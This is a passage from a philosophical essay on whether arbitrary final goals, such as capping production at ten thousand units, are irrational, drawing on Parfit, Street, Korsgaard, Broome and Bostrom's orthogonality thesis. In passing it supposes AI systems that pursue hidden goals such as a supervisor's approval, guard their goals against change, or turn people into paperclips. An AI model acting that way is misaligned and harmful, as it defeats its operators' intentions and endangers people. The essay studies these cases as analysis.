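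Parfit then describes a patient who wakes in hospital and cannot remember whether he has had his operation. The surgeons operate without anaesthetic and afterwards give a drug that removes the memory. Either he suffered for ten hours yesterday or he will suffer for one hour later today, and he hopes it was the ten hours. Most people would hope the same, and most would deny that this is irrational. Their concern depends on when the pain happens and drops sharply at the present moment. So the fault in the altruist and the Tuesday man must be that a mile and a Tuesday are differences that could not matter, while the difference between past and future perhaps could. A concern is not irrational merely because it depends on position and has a sharp edge. Parfit's principle gives no way to tell which differences could matter. In the hospital case people go by their own reactions, which is what a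 Humean would expect.

### Whether a cap draws the same kind of line

The one-mile limit excludes particular people, but a cap on an agent's goal excludes no particular unit, because the agent's utility function depends only on how many units there are. If the agent had made the same units in reverse order, the one it now treats as surplus would have counted, and the first would have been surplus.

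A defender of the cap can reply that the number already made is not obviously a "purely positional" property, as being on the far side of a line on a map is. Parfit's altruist treats two strangers differently although they differ only in where they live. The capped agent compares different totals, 10,000 and 10,001, and how many of something there already are often affects what another is worth. Someone with no coat badly needs one, but someone with twenty has little use for another, even if it is identical to the first.

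This reply answers only part of Parfit's complaint, which was also about the sharpness of the line. The owner of the coats loses interest gradually, but the capped agent values the first 10,000 units equally and the next one not at all, like the man who halves his concern at twelve months. Suppose we replace the cap with a smooth decline, so that a unit is worth half as much for every 5,000 made before it. Each unit is then worth only about 0.014 per cent less than the one before, and however many the agent makes, their combined value never exceeds about 7,200 times that of the first. But the figure of 5,000 is as arbitrary as the cap was. So Parfit's objection is to sudden drops in an agent's concern, and a designer could meet it by smoothing the curve without justifying any of the numbers.

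It matters more what the limit applies to. The Tuesday man's preference looks mistaken because pain is bad in the same way whatever the day. If units matter only because the agent happens to want them, nothing outside the goal makes unit 10,001 a similar case that the agent has wrongly ignored. Parfit could still criticise the agent, because he also thinks it irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting. But that criticism applies to the first unit as much as to the last.

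Now suppose that the agent's goal is to feed people, and that U(n) = min(n, 10,000), where n is the number fed. The 10,001st person is as hungry as the others. The agent would have fed her if she had come earlier, but that hardly excuses the agent, since the altruist would also have helped the people beyond his mile if they had lived closer. The charge against the altruist therefore applies in full here, and it makes little difference whether a limit excludes particular individuals. The altruist's concern is open to criticism because the suffering he ignores matters as much as the suffering he relieves. A cap is open to the same criticism when it limits something that matters apart from the agent's wanting it.

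Parfit's remark about policies is a better defense of the people who build such an agent than of the agent itself. A relief agency with money for ten thousand meals may stop there and still care about everyone else. Designers who think a bounded agent is safer may pick ten thousand because they have to pick some number. But if they write that number into the agent's final goal, their policy becomes the agent's basic concern, and the agent is in the same position as the altruist.

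### Street's coherent eccentrics

All of this assumes that Parfit is right about his own cases. Sharon Street disputes his verdict on the Tuesday man in her paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She is a Humean of a sort, and holds that an agent's reasons depend on the values the agent starts with. This implies that there could be "ideally coherent eccentrics", people with very strange values who make no mistakes of fact or logic and whose values fit together perfectly. If the Tuesday man is one of them, he has no reason to avoid pain on Tuesdays. Many philosophers think this proves her view false. Street replies that the man seems irrational mainly because nobody has imagined him in enough detail.

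Richard Chappell (2009) sets out Street's two ways of filling in the case in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. In one, the man is indifferent only to future Tuesdays, and his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he arranges an agonising operation for the next day to spare himself a milder pain later in the week. On Tuesday he is horrified and tries to cancel it. If he expects this on Monday, he may make sure that he won't be able to. As Street sees it, the man on Monday and the man on Tuesday are in conflict, almost as if a different agent took over his body once a week. What he does on Monday then looks more like cruelty to another person than a failure to reason.

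In the other version his indifference lasts through Tuesday itself. Street calls this man Indy and imagines that an odd evolutionary history has given him regular cycles of detachment from pain, which happen to fall on Tuesdays. Chappell compares him to a Buddhist monk who distances himself from the pain of hot coals. Indy feels the pain but doesn't mind it, so he may not suffer in the ordinary way. If he doesn't, he has a good reason to have his operations on Tuesdays.

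Parfit's man is the one whose preferences change at midnight, since Parfit wrote that he cares in the normal way about what is happening to him throughout every Tuesday. Indy is a different character and much easier to sympathise with, which weakens Street's defence. In the version that fits Parfit's text, the comparison with two agents is in tension with Parfit's stipulation that the man knows he will be the one who suffers. Street can accept the stipulation and still say that the man's future desires give him no reason now, but then she is relying on her theory, and imagining the man in detail has helped her less.

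### Chappell's choice

Chappell thinks neither version isolates what Parfit's example is meant to test. Indy's pains feel different on Tuesdays, so his preferences may depend on that difference rather than on the day. In a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. Chappell proposes a third man, whose psychology is the same all week and whose preferences refer to Tuesday as such. If this man wrongly believes it is Wednesday, his pain is as agonising as on any other day.

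Chappell then offers a choice that separates the two motives. We can wait until Tuesday and connect Indy to a machine that gives him the complete experience of intense suffering, brainwashing him into thinking it is Wednesday if necessary, or we can wait until Wednesday and inflict only moderate suffering. If Indy is really indifferent to future Tuesdays, he will choose the intense suffering, and he is as irrational as Parfit thought, though he had seemed sensible. If he chooses the moderate suffering, he is sane, but he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays and was just lucky not to have any.

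Street could accept that Indy would choose the moderate suffering. She would then have shown something useful, that a man who books all his operations for Tuesdays might be reasonable, but she would have given up the example she set out to defend.

Her better option is to accept that a coherent eccentric would choose the intense suffering and deny that this is a mistake. Chappell's evidence that it is a mistake is that it seems like one, and he says himself that the judgement is intuitive. We would expect creatures who mind pain on every day of the week to react this way whether or not the eccentric was breaking a rule of reason. She could add that Chappell's third man is hard to make sense of. In the machine he is desperate for the pain to stop, but only because he believes that it is Wednesday. If someone told him what day it was, either he would grow calm, in which case his pain would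 change with his beliefs and he would be rather like Indy, or he would go on screaming while sincerely insisting that he didn't mind. Few people can imagine the screaming man well enough to be confident about what he has reason to do. Still, this difficulty does not make his choice look any more reasonable, and most readers will probably share Chappell's reaction.

This dispute affects the cap less than it may seem to. Chappell's thought experiment keeps the experience of suffering exactly the same and changes only the day. We cannot do the same with units that matter to nobody except the agent, because nothing about them stays equally good or bad once the agent stops caring about them. So someone could agree with everything Chappell says about the Tuesday man and have no objection to a limit of ten thousand.

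### Condemning the Tuesday man on Humean terms

Subjectivists trace all reasons to an agent's desires, but some agree with Parfit that everyone has a reason to avoid future agony. David Sobel adds a principle of rationality to his subjectivism. If someone will have a reason to get something later, she has a reason now to help bring it about. Agony is by definition a state that the sufferer wants to end, so Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays will have a reason to avoid his pain when Tuesday comes. The principle therefore gives him a reason on Monday to avoid it. Sobel compares the principle to the rule that people should take the means to their ends, which subjectivists accept although it applies to everyone.

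Shemmer (2019), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks that Sobel's defence of the principle is circular. Sobel says that following it serves the agent's concerns, but whether future concerns should count now is what is in dispute. Sobel also argues that a person's future reasons belong to her now because her future self is the same person. Shemmer answers that his birthday in ten years is also his, and he need not celebrate it today. He imagines that he will one day lose his intellectual interests and live for money, and he doubts that he must start saving now for a life that doesn't attract him. Shemmer still holds that future reasons sometimes count in the present, because people can have good grounds for adopting stable policies towards their own future. He therefore also disagrees with Street and others who hold that only current desires provide reasons.

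In *Parfit's Ethics*, Chappell further objects to Sobel that the principle might give the Tuesday man a reason to act, but gives him no reason to *want* to avoid agony. The principle also treats all future desires alike, so if the man were going to want agony without enjoying it in any way, that desire would have the same standing as a desire to avoid it.

Even if Sobel is right, his principle gives no grounds for criticising the one-mile limit or the cap. The strangers beyond the mile want help, but their desires are not the altruist's. The capped agent will never want unit 10,001, so it will have no later reason that the principle could turn into a present one. A subjectivist who wants to criticise all of these concerns needs a rule about how an agent's present desires should fit together.

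### Whether a more unified set of desires is more rational

The philosopher Michael Smith proposed a rule of this kind in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He argued that people can improve their desires in much the same way they improve their beliefs. Someone with many specific desires can ask whether a more general desire would explain and justify them. If adding it would make the set more unified, the new set is rationally preferable to the old.

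The altruist wants to help a flooded family two streets away, a shopkeeper half a mile away whose shop burned down, and a widow nine-tenths of a mile away. A general concern for people in distress would explain all three desires, and it would extend to the family at a mile and a quarter. The one-mile limit does not help explain why the widow's trouble matters. If he dropped it, his desires would be more coherent, and on Smith's view he would be more rational. This criticism relies on what he already cares about, not on independent truths about what is worth wanting.

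Chappell calls this a structural requirement because it rules out combinations of desires without ruling out any single one. He thinks a sophisticated subjectivist can accept it, but that it doesn't go far enough. The Tuesday man could satisfy it by becoming indifferent to agony on every day of the week. His desires would then treat like cases alike, but he would still be irrational.

For the capped agent, the result of Smith's test depends on how we describe its goal. If the agent has a separate desire for each of its first 10,000 units, a general desire for units would explain them all and would also cover the next one. Unity would then favour replacing min(n, 10,000) with the unlimited goal n, which is the opposite of what someone who set the limit for safety would want. The agent could also achieve unity by wanting no units. But if it has a single desire about the total, as its utility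 function suggests, its desires are already as unified as they could be, and Smith's test gives no reason to change them.

A Humean can reply more generally that unity is a taste. Some people like their concerns to follow from a few principles, and others are happy with a mixture. Rawls's man who lives to count blades of grass has a more unified set of desires than someone who loves her children, Bach and motorcycles, but hardly anyone would call him more rational. The demand for unity is also hard to limit. To meet it, the altruist would have to extend his concern from people within a mile to everyone, and then perhaps to animals, plants and stones, since each extension removes another exception. The most uniform attitude would be to care about everything equally, which would leave him with no preferences. Smith must therefore say which exceptions spoil the unity of a set of desires and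 which are sensible distinctions, a question Parfit's principle also left open.

Smith could answer that subjectivists already accept some rules about how desires fit together, such as the rule that preferences must be transitive. But someone who breaks that rule can be made worse off by her own standards. If she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, she will pay a little to exchange B for A, then A for C, then C for B, and will end up with what she started with and less money. The altruist and the capped agent rank all their options consistently, so nobody could exploit them in this way. The comparison with beliefs has a similar weakness. A theory that unifies many observations is attractive partly because it is more likely to be true, but on the Humean view desires are not true or false, so unifying them has no such advantage. Smith's rule is easiest to defend if we assume that some things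 really are worth wanting and that unified desires are a sign of having found them, but a Humean rejects that assumption.

Feldman and Hazlett observe in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution* that many theories of practical reason treat emotional harmony as an ideal. They argue that ambivalence, by which they mean inconsistent desires that a person has not resolved, is sometimes the appropriate response. If they are right, desires that are untidy but consistent should be even easier to defend.

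If unity is a taste, an agent with that taste may still drop its cap because of it. An agent without it will keep stopping at ten thousand, even if Smith is right that stopping there is less than fully rational. Bostrom similarly uses the Tuesday man to argue that someone with irrational basic preferences may still be extremely good at getting what he wants.

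## Korsgaard's patient who refuses injections: whether using means commits an agent to judging its ends

Parfit's case against arbitrary ends relies on truths about what is worth wanting, and a Humean can deny that there are any. Korsgaard starts from a principle most Humeans accept, the instrumental principle that people ought to take the means to their ends. She argues that nobody who refuses to judge ends is entitled to it. If she is right, a defender of the cap who holds that the number ten thousand can't be criticized also can't criticize an agent for pursuing it badly.

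### Howard and the rule that nobody can break

The example comes from *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (Korsgaard 2008), first published in 1997. Howard, who is in his thirties, needs a course of injections now to live past fifty. He has a horror of injections and refuses. He doesn't secretly want to die young, and without the horror he would have the treatment.

Most people would call Howard irrational, but a Humean has trouble saying why. If his fear has persuaded him that the treatment won't work, he has made a mistake about the facts, like the man who thinks petrol is gin. *The Myth of Egoism* (Korsgaard 1999) distinguishes such mistakes from practical irrationality.

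Suppose Howard knows all the facts. The Humean can say that Howard would rather avoid needles than live past fifty. If so, he has chosen an excellent means to his end, and, in Korsgaard's words, "there is no irrationality in the case" (quoted in the blog post *Korsgaard 03*, 2018).

We can make the same move whenever someone fails to take the means to a supposed end. If Howard books the injections and then stays at home, we can say that by then he preferred staying at home. Korsgaard thinks Hume must accept this, since on her reading he treats whatever people do as what they most want. Nobody could then break the instrumental principle, so it would describe how people behave without guiding them.

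In *The Myth of Egoism*, Korsgaard gives the example of "you ought to see a dentist". If this means only that you would go if you understood what your toothache will lead to, it is a prediction, like saying that someone who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now. We might also be able to predict that people will cry and stamp their feet when criticised, but nobody thinks reason requires them to.

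Hubin compares the trouble to the king in *The Little Prince*, who wants above all to be obeyed. When the little prince yawns, the king forbids yawning. The prince says he can't help it, so the king orders him to yawn. When the prince then finds he can't, the king orders him to yawn sometimes and sometimes not. Nobody ever disobeys this king because he changes his orders to fit what people do, and for the same reason he has no authority.

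Hubin thinks Korsgaard's test is slightly too strict. He imagines taking part in Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, in which people believed they were giving electric shocks to a stranger. He refuses to press the button because he follows a norm against harming innocent people. The shocks were fake, so he couldn't have broken the norm by pressing it, but it still guided him. Hubin thinks the king's commands are flawed because the king fits them to whatever his subjects were going to do anyway. With that correction, he agrees with Korsgaard that a theory on which people's ends are whatever they do gives no guidance.

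The instrumental principle therefore makes sense only if an agent can fail to pursue its ends. Korsgaard sees two ways to allow for this. We could say that a person's ends are what she has reason to want, but then we are using reason to judge ends. Or we could say that they are what she "really" wants, as opposed to what attracts her at the moment. Then we have to explain why Howard ought to follow his wish for a long life over his horror of needles, since both are real. Korsgaard thinks any explanation will be a further requirement of reason, which instrumentalism doesn't allow. In her own account, the instrumental principle applies to ends that an agent *wills*. Willing an end means committing oneself to bringing it about, and so to taking the means even when they turn out to be frightening. She concludes that nobody is required to take the means to any end unless there are also some ends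 that people are required to have.

### An agent that makes 10,500 units

Suppose the agent that is meant to want 10,000 units makes 10,500. We might think it made a mistake, or that it had a different goal all along.

If the agent's goal is a simple cap, it is indifferent to the extra 500 units, and it would be at fault only if it used something on them that it needed for the first 10,000. If its goal is a two-sided target, U(n) = −|n − 10,000|, it has scored −500 when it could have scored zero. A counter that misses one unit in every twenty-one would explain this. But perhaps the agent wanted 10,500, or had no limit and stopped because the machinery broke down. The factory's output is the same in all these cases. As Hubin says of choices in general, we can never learn from behaviour alone which features of a situation matter to the agent. Someone who defines the agent's goal by its output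 can't say whether it erred or predict what it will do once engineers have repaired the line.

Humeans answer that we can identify a goal separately from the conduct we are assessing. Hubin does this for people by distinguishing what they do, what they pursue and what they value for its own sake. Amelia, the woman with the overbearing mother, keeps saying things that start arguments although she isn't trying to start any, so her conduct can fail to serve what she pursues. She might also pursue harmony because she thinks it will eventually lead to a healthier relationship, when only standing up for herself would do that. In that case, what she pursues wouldn't serve what she values for its own sake.

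With some machines the separation is easier. If the agent's program contains the formula −|n − 10,000| and uses it to rank plans, we can say that 10,500 is 500 too many without asking whether 10,000 is a good number. This answers Korsgaard's charge that an instrumentalist cannot account for error.

The formula doesn't fully settle what the agent's goal is, though. If n stands for the reading on the faulty counter, the agent hit its target, because the reading was exactly 10,000. To tell whether it wanted units or readings, we would need to know what it would do if it learned that the counter was faulty. An agent that wanted units would repair the counter, while one that wanted readings might prefer it broken. So even a written goal depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it.

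Many systems, including people and language models, have no written goal. A language model's behaviour comes from a vast number of settings adjusted in training. Suppose a language model runs the factory, and its instructions say to make ten thousand units. If it makes 10,500, the instructions show what its operators wanted, but the model may have been pursuing something else, such as a supervisor's approval. To find out, we could see whether it stops at the number on other days, or whether it treats the surplus as a fault when someone points it out. Sometimes this evidence will clearly favour one goal, but sometimes several goals will fit it equally well, and then we may be unable to say whether the model made a mistake. We could easily then adjust the supposed goal to match the output, as the king adjusted his commands. Judging whether a goal is good would not help us identify the model's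 goal, because a bad goal could fit the evidence best.

If Howard would gladly take the medicine as a pill, and would pay a hypnotist to rid him of his fear, then he does want to live past fifty. *Korsgaard 03* argues that his horror gives him a reason to avoid the needle, while his other desires give him strong reasons to get rid of the horror. A Humean can therefore criticise Howard for not seeing a therapist, but not for refusing the injection today. A Humean who distinguishes a desire's momentary force from its standing strength can also say that Howard's panic pushes him harder than his real aversion to needles warrants. But if the aversion really is that strong, the Humean cannot criticise his refusal. Many people will think this verdict is wrong, and their reaction is the best evidence the example provides for Korsgaard's view.

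### Does the instrumental principle need anything behind it?

Korsgaard also charges that a Humean who says people ought to pursue what they really want has already gone beyond instrumentalism. Hubin replies that this is what neo-Humeans have been saying all along, and quotes the philosopher David Lewis's remark that "what is already there cannot be added". He thinks her real complaint is that ends need grounds, a complaint he has already answered with his comparison with law.

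R. Jay Wallace shares more of Korsgaard's starting point. In *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason* (2001), he accepts that wanting something doesn't by itself require someone to take the means to it, and that people actively commit themselves to what they do. But he denies that committing oneself to an end means endorsing it. On the first warm day of the summer term, a teacher may go to the beach without believing that the pleasure is any reason to skip his class. He still has to work out how to get there, and he can do this well or badly. Many people are very good at putting off work they think they should be doing.

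Wallace traces the instrumental principle to rules about belief. Someone who intends an end believes that she can achieve it. If she also believes that she can achieve it only by intending a certain step, and knows that she doesn't intend that step, her beliefs conflict. An agent could therefore think its target of ten thousand silly, be committed to it anyway, and be irrational if it didn't intend to order the steel it knew it needed. If Howard accepts that he will die by fifty, his beliefs are consistent, so he isn't irrational on Wallace's account either.

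Quinn's worry about creating reasons out of nothing applies to intentions too. One solution is to say that a person's reasons for the means come entirely from her reasons for the end, so her intention adds nothing. *Intention and Prediction in Means End Reasoning* (2020) argues that this fails when someone has several permissible options that exclude one another. Suppose a designer has equally good reasons for a production run of nine, ten or eleven thousand, and picks ten. If her choice made no difference, she would still have as much reason to order steel for nine thousand as for ten. So an arbitrary choice must be able to affect which means are appropriate, even though it doesn't show that the chosen number was better.

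Finlay (2009), in *Against all reason?*, doubts that there is any general instrumental norm. He opposes the rationalist argument that even Humeans need one norm that doesn't depend on anyone's desires, and that once they accept it they have no principled way to refuse others. Finlay says that we would have to be able to reasonably expect people to follow such a norm, that they would also have to be able to violate it, and that no version meets both conditions. The rule "take the means to whatever you now want most" is reasonable, but it is unclear how Howard could break it. He could easily break the rule "take the means to whatever you once set out to do", but someone who has changed his mind needn't follow it. Finlay's alternative is that each desire for an end brings its own requirement to pursue the means. The agent's desire for units would then by itself make ordering steel appropriate.

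In "Humean Doubts about Categorical Imperatives", in Millgram's *Varieties of practical reasoning* (2001), James Dreier argues for the opposite answer, that Humeans should accept the instrumental norm as binding whatever people want. A woman might want a drink of water and know that the tap is in the kitchen, yet not be moved at all by this combination. If we gave her a further desire to take the means to her ends, going to the kitchen would be a means to satisfying that desire too, and means don't move her. In Lewis Carroll's similar story, a tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but won't draw the conclusion. Every time Achilles gets him to accept the rule of inference as well, the tortoise treats it as one more premise. No desire could supply what the woman lacks, so the instrumental norm can't depend on a desire to follow it.

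*Practical Nihilism* describes Korsgaard's strategy as a war on two fronts. Instrumentalists stand between people who think there are no practical reasons and people who think some reasons bind everyone, whatever they want. Korsgaard argues that any argument that takes someone from the first position to instrumentalism can also take them on to the second. Dreier's argument is an exception. He defends the instrumental norm on the ground that an agent without it can't act on any of her desires. This doesn't support a rule against arbitrary ends, because an agent can act perfectly well without one. A Humean who accepts the instrumental norm for Dreier's reason therefore doesn't have to accept a ban on unexplained numbers.

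### From endorsing an end to limiting it

Korsgaard's positive account of rational principles doesn't depend on refuting Humeans. In *The Myth of Egoism* she compares these principles to the grammar of English, which describes how people construct sentences when they speak English and is also the standard for doing so. She thinks the instrumental principle similarly describes what it is to will an end rather than merely wish for it.

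*Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out how Korsgaard gets from there to morality. People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it, and once they do, the desire alone can't settle the matter, so they need a principle. She thinks that if the principle is to be their own, and not imposed by inclination or an outside authority, it must be Kant's Categorical Imperative, which requires them to act only on principles that could hold as laws for everyone. She also argues that people's ends have value because people choose them, so they must value their own capacity to choose, which she calls their humanity, and must value it in others.

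Particular roles also give people reasons. In the encyclopedia's example, Camille is an artist, a French citizen and Auguste's lover, and each role gives her special obligations. But these roles bind her only if she can endorse them on reflection. A Mafioso may be loyal and find meaning in his role, but he can't justify his conduct on principles that could hold for everyone, so Korsgaard thinks he fails as a rational agent.

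Critics dispute almost every step of this argument. The conditions that make something valuable needn't be valuable themselves. Nobody could admire a fresco without the wall behind it, but the wall may be worthless. And even if someone must value her own humanity, it takes a further argument to show that she must value a stranger's.

Street denies that reflection by itself leads anyone to morality. As in the case of the Tuesday man, she appeals to an agent's "particular, contingently given, evaluative starting points", a phrase Walden (2018) quotes in *Practical Reason Not as Such*. Another of her coherent eccentrics is a Caligula who wants above all to torture people for fun. On her view, he has no reason to stop. Korsgaard would deny that he is coherent, since he must value the same capacity that he violates in his victims.

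Street thinks the claim that every agent must value humanity can be read in two ways. It may state a truth about value that holds whatever anyone's attitudes are, but Kantians like Korsgaard are trying to do without such truths. Or it may be true because of what the word "agent" means, as "parents have children" is true because of what "parent" means. In that case, learning that it is true gives no one a reason to value humanity, just as learning what "parent" means gives a childless man no reason to have children.

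David Enoch (2006) raises a related objection. He imagines someone who accepts that agents must live up to certain standards but doesn't mind whether he counts as an agent. He is happy to be a "shmagent", who is just like an agent except that he ignores those standards. A Kantian can answer that the shmagent can't opt out, because by asking why he should be an agent, he is already looking for reasons, as agents do. Enoch grants that agency may be inescapable but denies that this makes its standards binding, just as being unable to escape doesn't give a prisoner a reason to be a good prisoner.

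Korsgaard's account also has to pass her own test. If acting just is following the Categorical Imperative, it seems nobody could act and violate it. Lindeman calls this a prominent objection to theories that derive norms from what a thing essentially is, and *Critical Notice of Christine M. Korsgaard Self-Constitution* lists explaining how immoral action is possible among the main tasks of Korsgaard's later book. She usually answers that actions, like houses, can be defective. A house with a leaking roof is still a house, though a bad one. That seems right about houses, but it means that Caligula is still acting, though badly, and he may not care about acting well.

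Kantians have another reply to Street, which resembles an argument Alan Gewirth made in the 1970s. It uses the instrumental principle, which Street accepts. Most instrumental reasons depend on a particular end. A woman who wants a drink has a reason to drink the water in front of her, but she loses that reason if she stops wanting a drink. Some things, though, are necessary for pursuing any end at all. Anyone who acts has to be alive, even a man planning his suicide. So every agent has a reason to secure these general means simply because it is an agent, whatever it wants. Street must then either reject the instrumental principle, and lose part of her own account of how values bind people, or accept that there are reasons every agent has, which she denied.

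The dilemma is a good one, but it proves less than Korsgaard wanted. Caligula also needs to be alive, so the argument gives him a reason to look after himself but no reason to spare anyone else. Likewise, the maker of units has a reason to stay in working order until it has finished, whether its goal is ten thousand units or nine. Unless a further step connects an agent's own needs to other people's, the argument doesn't restrict what the agent's final goal can be.

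### Whether reflection would reject the number

If Korsgaard is right that every agent must be able to endorse its ends as a Kantian requires, then the maker of units has to ask whether it can endorse stopping at ten thousand.

The Categorical Imperative doesn't seem to forbid a goal of making a fixed number of units. If everybody who made things stopped at a set number, the world would go on much as before, and nobody would be deceived or coerced. This is as true of nine thousand as of ten thousand, so the test permits both numbers and requires neither. *Constructivism in Metaethics* notes that, on Korsgaard's view, people may act on any desire that survives reflection. A desire can survive because nothing is wrong with it, even if nothing is particularly good about it. The Kantian test would reject a goal of making units by forced labour, or of deceiving ten thousand people, because of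 the forced labour or the deception, and changing the number wouldn't help.

Even a cap on helping people passes Kant's universal law test more easily than we might expect. Kant thought the duty to help others leaves people some latitude about how much to do. An agent that feeds ten thousand people and then stops ignores someone just as hungry, which was the objection to Parfit's altruist. But if everybody fed ten thousand people and then stopped, nobody would be hungry. A Kantian who wanted to criticise this agent would have to ask whether its attitude to the next person respects her or treats her as not counting.

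Korsgaard's Kantian requirement that reasons be general does not by itself rule out an arbitrary limit, such as stopping at ten thousand units. She holds that to act for a reason is to claim that the reason would be valid on other occasions of the same type. If the agent made the ten-thousandth unit because it was a unit, it has the same reason to make the next. But the agent can say that it made the ten-thousandth unit because the total was still below ten thousand, which is also a general reason, since it would apply whenever the total was too low. Any arbitrary line can become part of a general principle in this way, including a line one mile from someone's house. To exclude such principles, we would need a rule about which distinctions a principle may draw.

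Walden suggests a source of reasons that neither Korsgaard nor Street allows for. In Walden's example, a man called Igor joins the queue at a museum without weighing up the advantages, because he has absorbed a custom that shapes how he sees the situation. Walden argues that such customs can help determine what people have reason to do. Many otherwise arbitrary numbers might gain some support this way, such as the dozen in which shops sell eggs. But Walden adds that if Igor were the only person who had ever queued, he would be following a private whim. The same is true of an agent that nobody else resembles, following a number that nobody else uses.

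All of this assumes that the agent reflects on its goal. A capable machine might not, though Wolfhart Totschnig argues that a fully autonomous AI could revise its final goal. A program that ranks plans by a formula without ever evaluating the formula may fall outside the Kantian view. It wouldn't be violating the requirement to endorse its ends, because that requirement applies to beings that can question their ends.

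### Maurice's holidays

Many Humeans give reason one role besides choosing means, which is to require that preferences be consistent. They hold that any consistent set of preferences is rationally acceptable, and the capped agent's preferences are consistent. John Broome attacks this moderate position in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). He argues that no one can break the consistency rules unless reason also limits which differences between outcomes may matter.

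His example is Maurice, who is choosing a holiday. Given a choice between Rome and staying at home, Maurice stays at home, because sightseeing bores him. Given Rome or mountaineering, he chooses Rome, because mountaineering frightens him. But given mountaineering or staying at home, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay behind. He seems to prefer home to Rome, Rome to the mountains, and the mountains to home, which violates transitivity.

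Maurice can defend himself by distinguishing two ways of staying at home. Staying at home after turning down Rome is comfortable, while staying at home after turning down the mountains is cowardly. He therefore has a non-circular ranking of four outcomes, from best to worst: home having refused Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home having refused mountaineering.

The defence is reasonable, but anyone could offer a similar one. Hubin describes a spa that charges a dollar to enter each room. Arnold pays for the Jacuzzi, then the sauna, then the pool, and then the Jacuzzi again. He behaves just like the person with circular preferences who pays for a series of exchanges and ends up where she started. We don't call Arnold irrational, because he has enjoyed each room in turn. But the person with circular preferences could also say that she wanted to own each thing for a while. If any difference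 between outcomes can count, nobody's preferences are ever inconsistent.

Broome concludes that we must limit which differences count, and proposes treating two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. But then reason sometimes requires people to be indifferent. Moderate Humeans deny that we can judge preferences themselves by reason in this way, so they must either accept such judgements or give up the idea that inconsistent preferences are irrational.

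The obvious Humean reply is that a difference counts if the person cares about it, and Maurice cares about cowardice. He would then prefer one way of staying at home to the other. Broome points out that nobody could offer him that choice, since each way of staying at home depends on his having had a different alternative, so his choices can't directly reveal the preference. Still, Maurice might feel ashamed in one case and contented in the other, and a Humean who doesn't define preferences by choices can use that as evidence. Someone who felt no difference but still had circular preferences would be inconsistent by his own standards.

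*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) defends moderate Humeanism in another way. It argues that standard decision theory assumes the description of a choice already includes everything relevant to the agent, and so doesn't address whether that description is legitimate. This preserves the consistency rules, but they apply only once the description is settled. For the maker of units, the utility formula settles it. Utility depends only on n, so the other quantities the agent turned down can't matter to it, and circular choices would be a malfunction. People, and systems that acquired their goals in training, may have no such formula.

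If Broome is right, a Humean can no longer dismiss the question of whether it is rational to care about the 10,000th unit but not the 10,001st. But Broome's argument doesn't answer it. Someone could agree that reason forbids us to care about some differences, such as whether it is Tuesday, and still think that it allows an agent to lose interest at any number.

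## The paperclip maker that understands ethics: what the orthogonality thesis does and does not say

Korsgaard's demand that agents endorse their ends applies only to beings that can question those ends. Bostrom thinks a machine could be extremely capable whatever its ends were. His standard example is a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might understand human ethics better than any philosopher and still turn people into paperclips, because it would care about ethics only where doing so helped it make more paperclips.

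The *orthogonality thesis* generalises the example. Bostrom claims that almost every combination of intelligence and final goal is logically possible. An agent of any ability could devote itself to making paperclips, calculating the decimal places of pi or counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

He allows a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might lack the memory for complicated goals. A goal may also have to play a part in a system's decisions before it counts as the system's own, and that takes processing power and perhaps some intelligence. A mind that could modify itself and badly wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long.

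Armstrong thinks Bostrom's thesis is false if taken literally, so in *General Purpose Intelligence* he defends a narrower one. An agent that wants to be much less efficient is unlikely to become intelligent. An agent also couldn't function if its goal took five planets' worth of material to describe, or if it needed twenty years to check what its goal was. Armstrong therefore claims only that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is simple enough to use and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

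A cap of ten thousand easily meets both conditions, since a computer can store the number in fourteen binary digits. Strictly, Armstrong's restriction rules out all but finitely many caps, because any agent has room to describe only finitely many numbers, but nobody is likely to want a cap that it rules out.

### Why Bostrom writes about intelligence and not rationality

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He avoids "rationality" because some philosophers use it to cover more than that. Parfit's Tuesday man, for instance, could be excellent at getting what he wants, and so intelligent in Bostrom's sense, even if he is irrational.

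He treats morality in the same way. Even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, an agent could be a superb planner and lack the faculty needed to grasp them fully. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a website that explains AI theory, adds that redefining "intelligent" would not change what such an agent could do. If it could build a shell around a star to collect its energy, it would be just as powerful whether or not philosophers called it intelligent.

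This definition makes the thesis easier to defend, but it also means that the thesis does not bear on the dispute between Hume and his critics. Parfit could accept that a machine that stops at ten thousand could have any level of intelligence, and still hold that what it wants is irrational. Citing the orthogonality thesis in defence of the cap shows only that the cap would not make the agent a worse planner.

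Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, objects that the man Street described, who is in conflict with his own future self, is a bad planner too, because Bostrom thinks capable agents protect their present goals from change. This may undermine Bostrom's example, but it doesn't affect the maker of units, whose goal is the same every day.

### Three ways to do without Hume

The Humean theory of motivation would block one objection to the orthogonality thesis. An opponent might argue that a sufficiently intelligent AI would form certain beliefs, such as that paperclips are worthless, and that these beliefs would give it new motives. This objection fails if beliefs never motivate without a desire. But Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if some beliefs can motivate on their own.

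An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to outweigh any beliefs that motivate it. A machine that realised its number was arbitrary might be slightly inclined to drop it, as a smoker may be slightly inclined to quit, and still want to make its ten thousand more paperclips. Alternatively, an agent might reach any level of intelligence without acquiring such beliefs. It could know everything about steel, markets and human psychology and never conclude that an arbitrary goal is a bad one. Finally, Bostrom suggests that designers might build a powerful system with nothing like human beliefs or desires, so that theories of human motivation would not apply to it.

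The suggestion about an alien system proves little by itself. Bostrom has to add that designers could make such a system pursue any given goal, which is close to what he is trying to establish. Armstrong offers an independent argument for that conclusion.

### Armstrong's argument that such agents can exist

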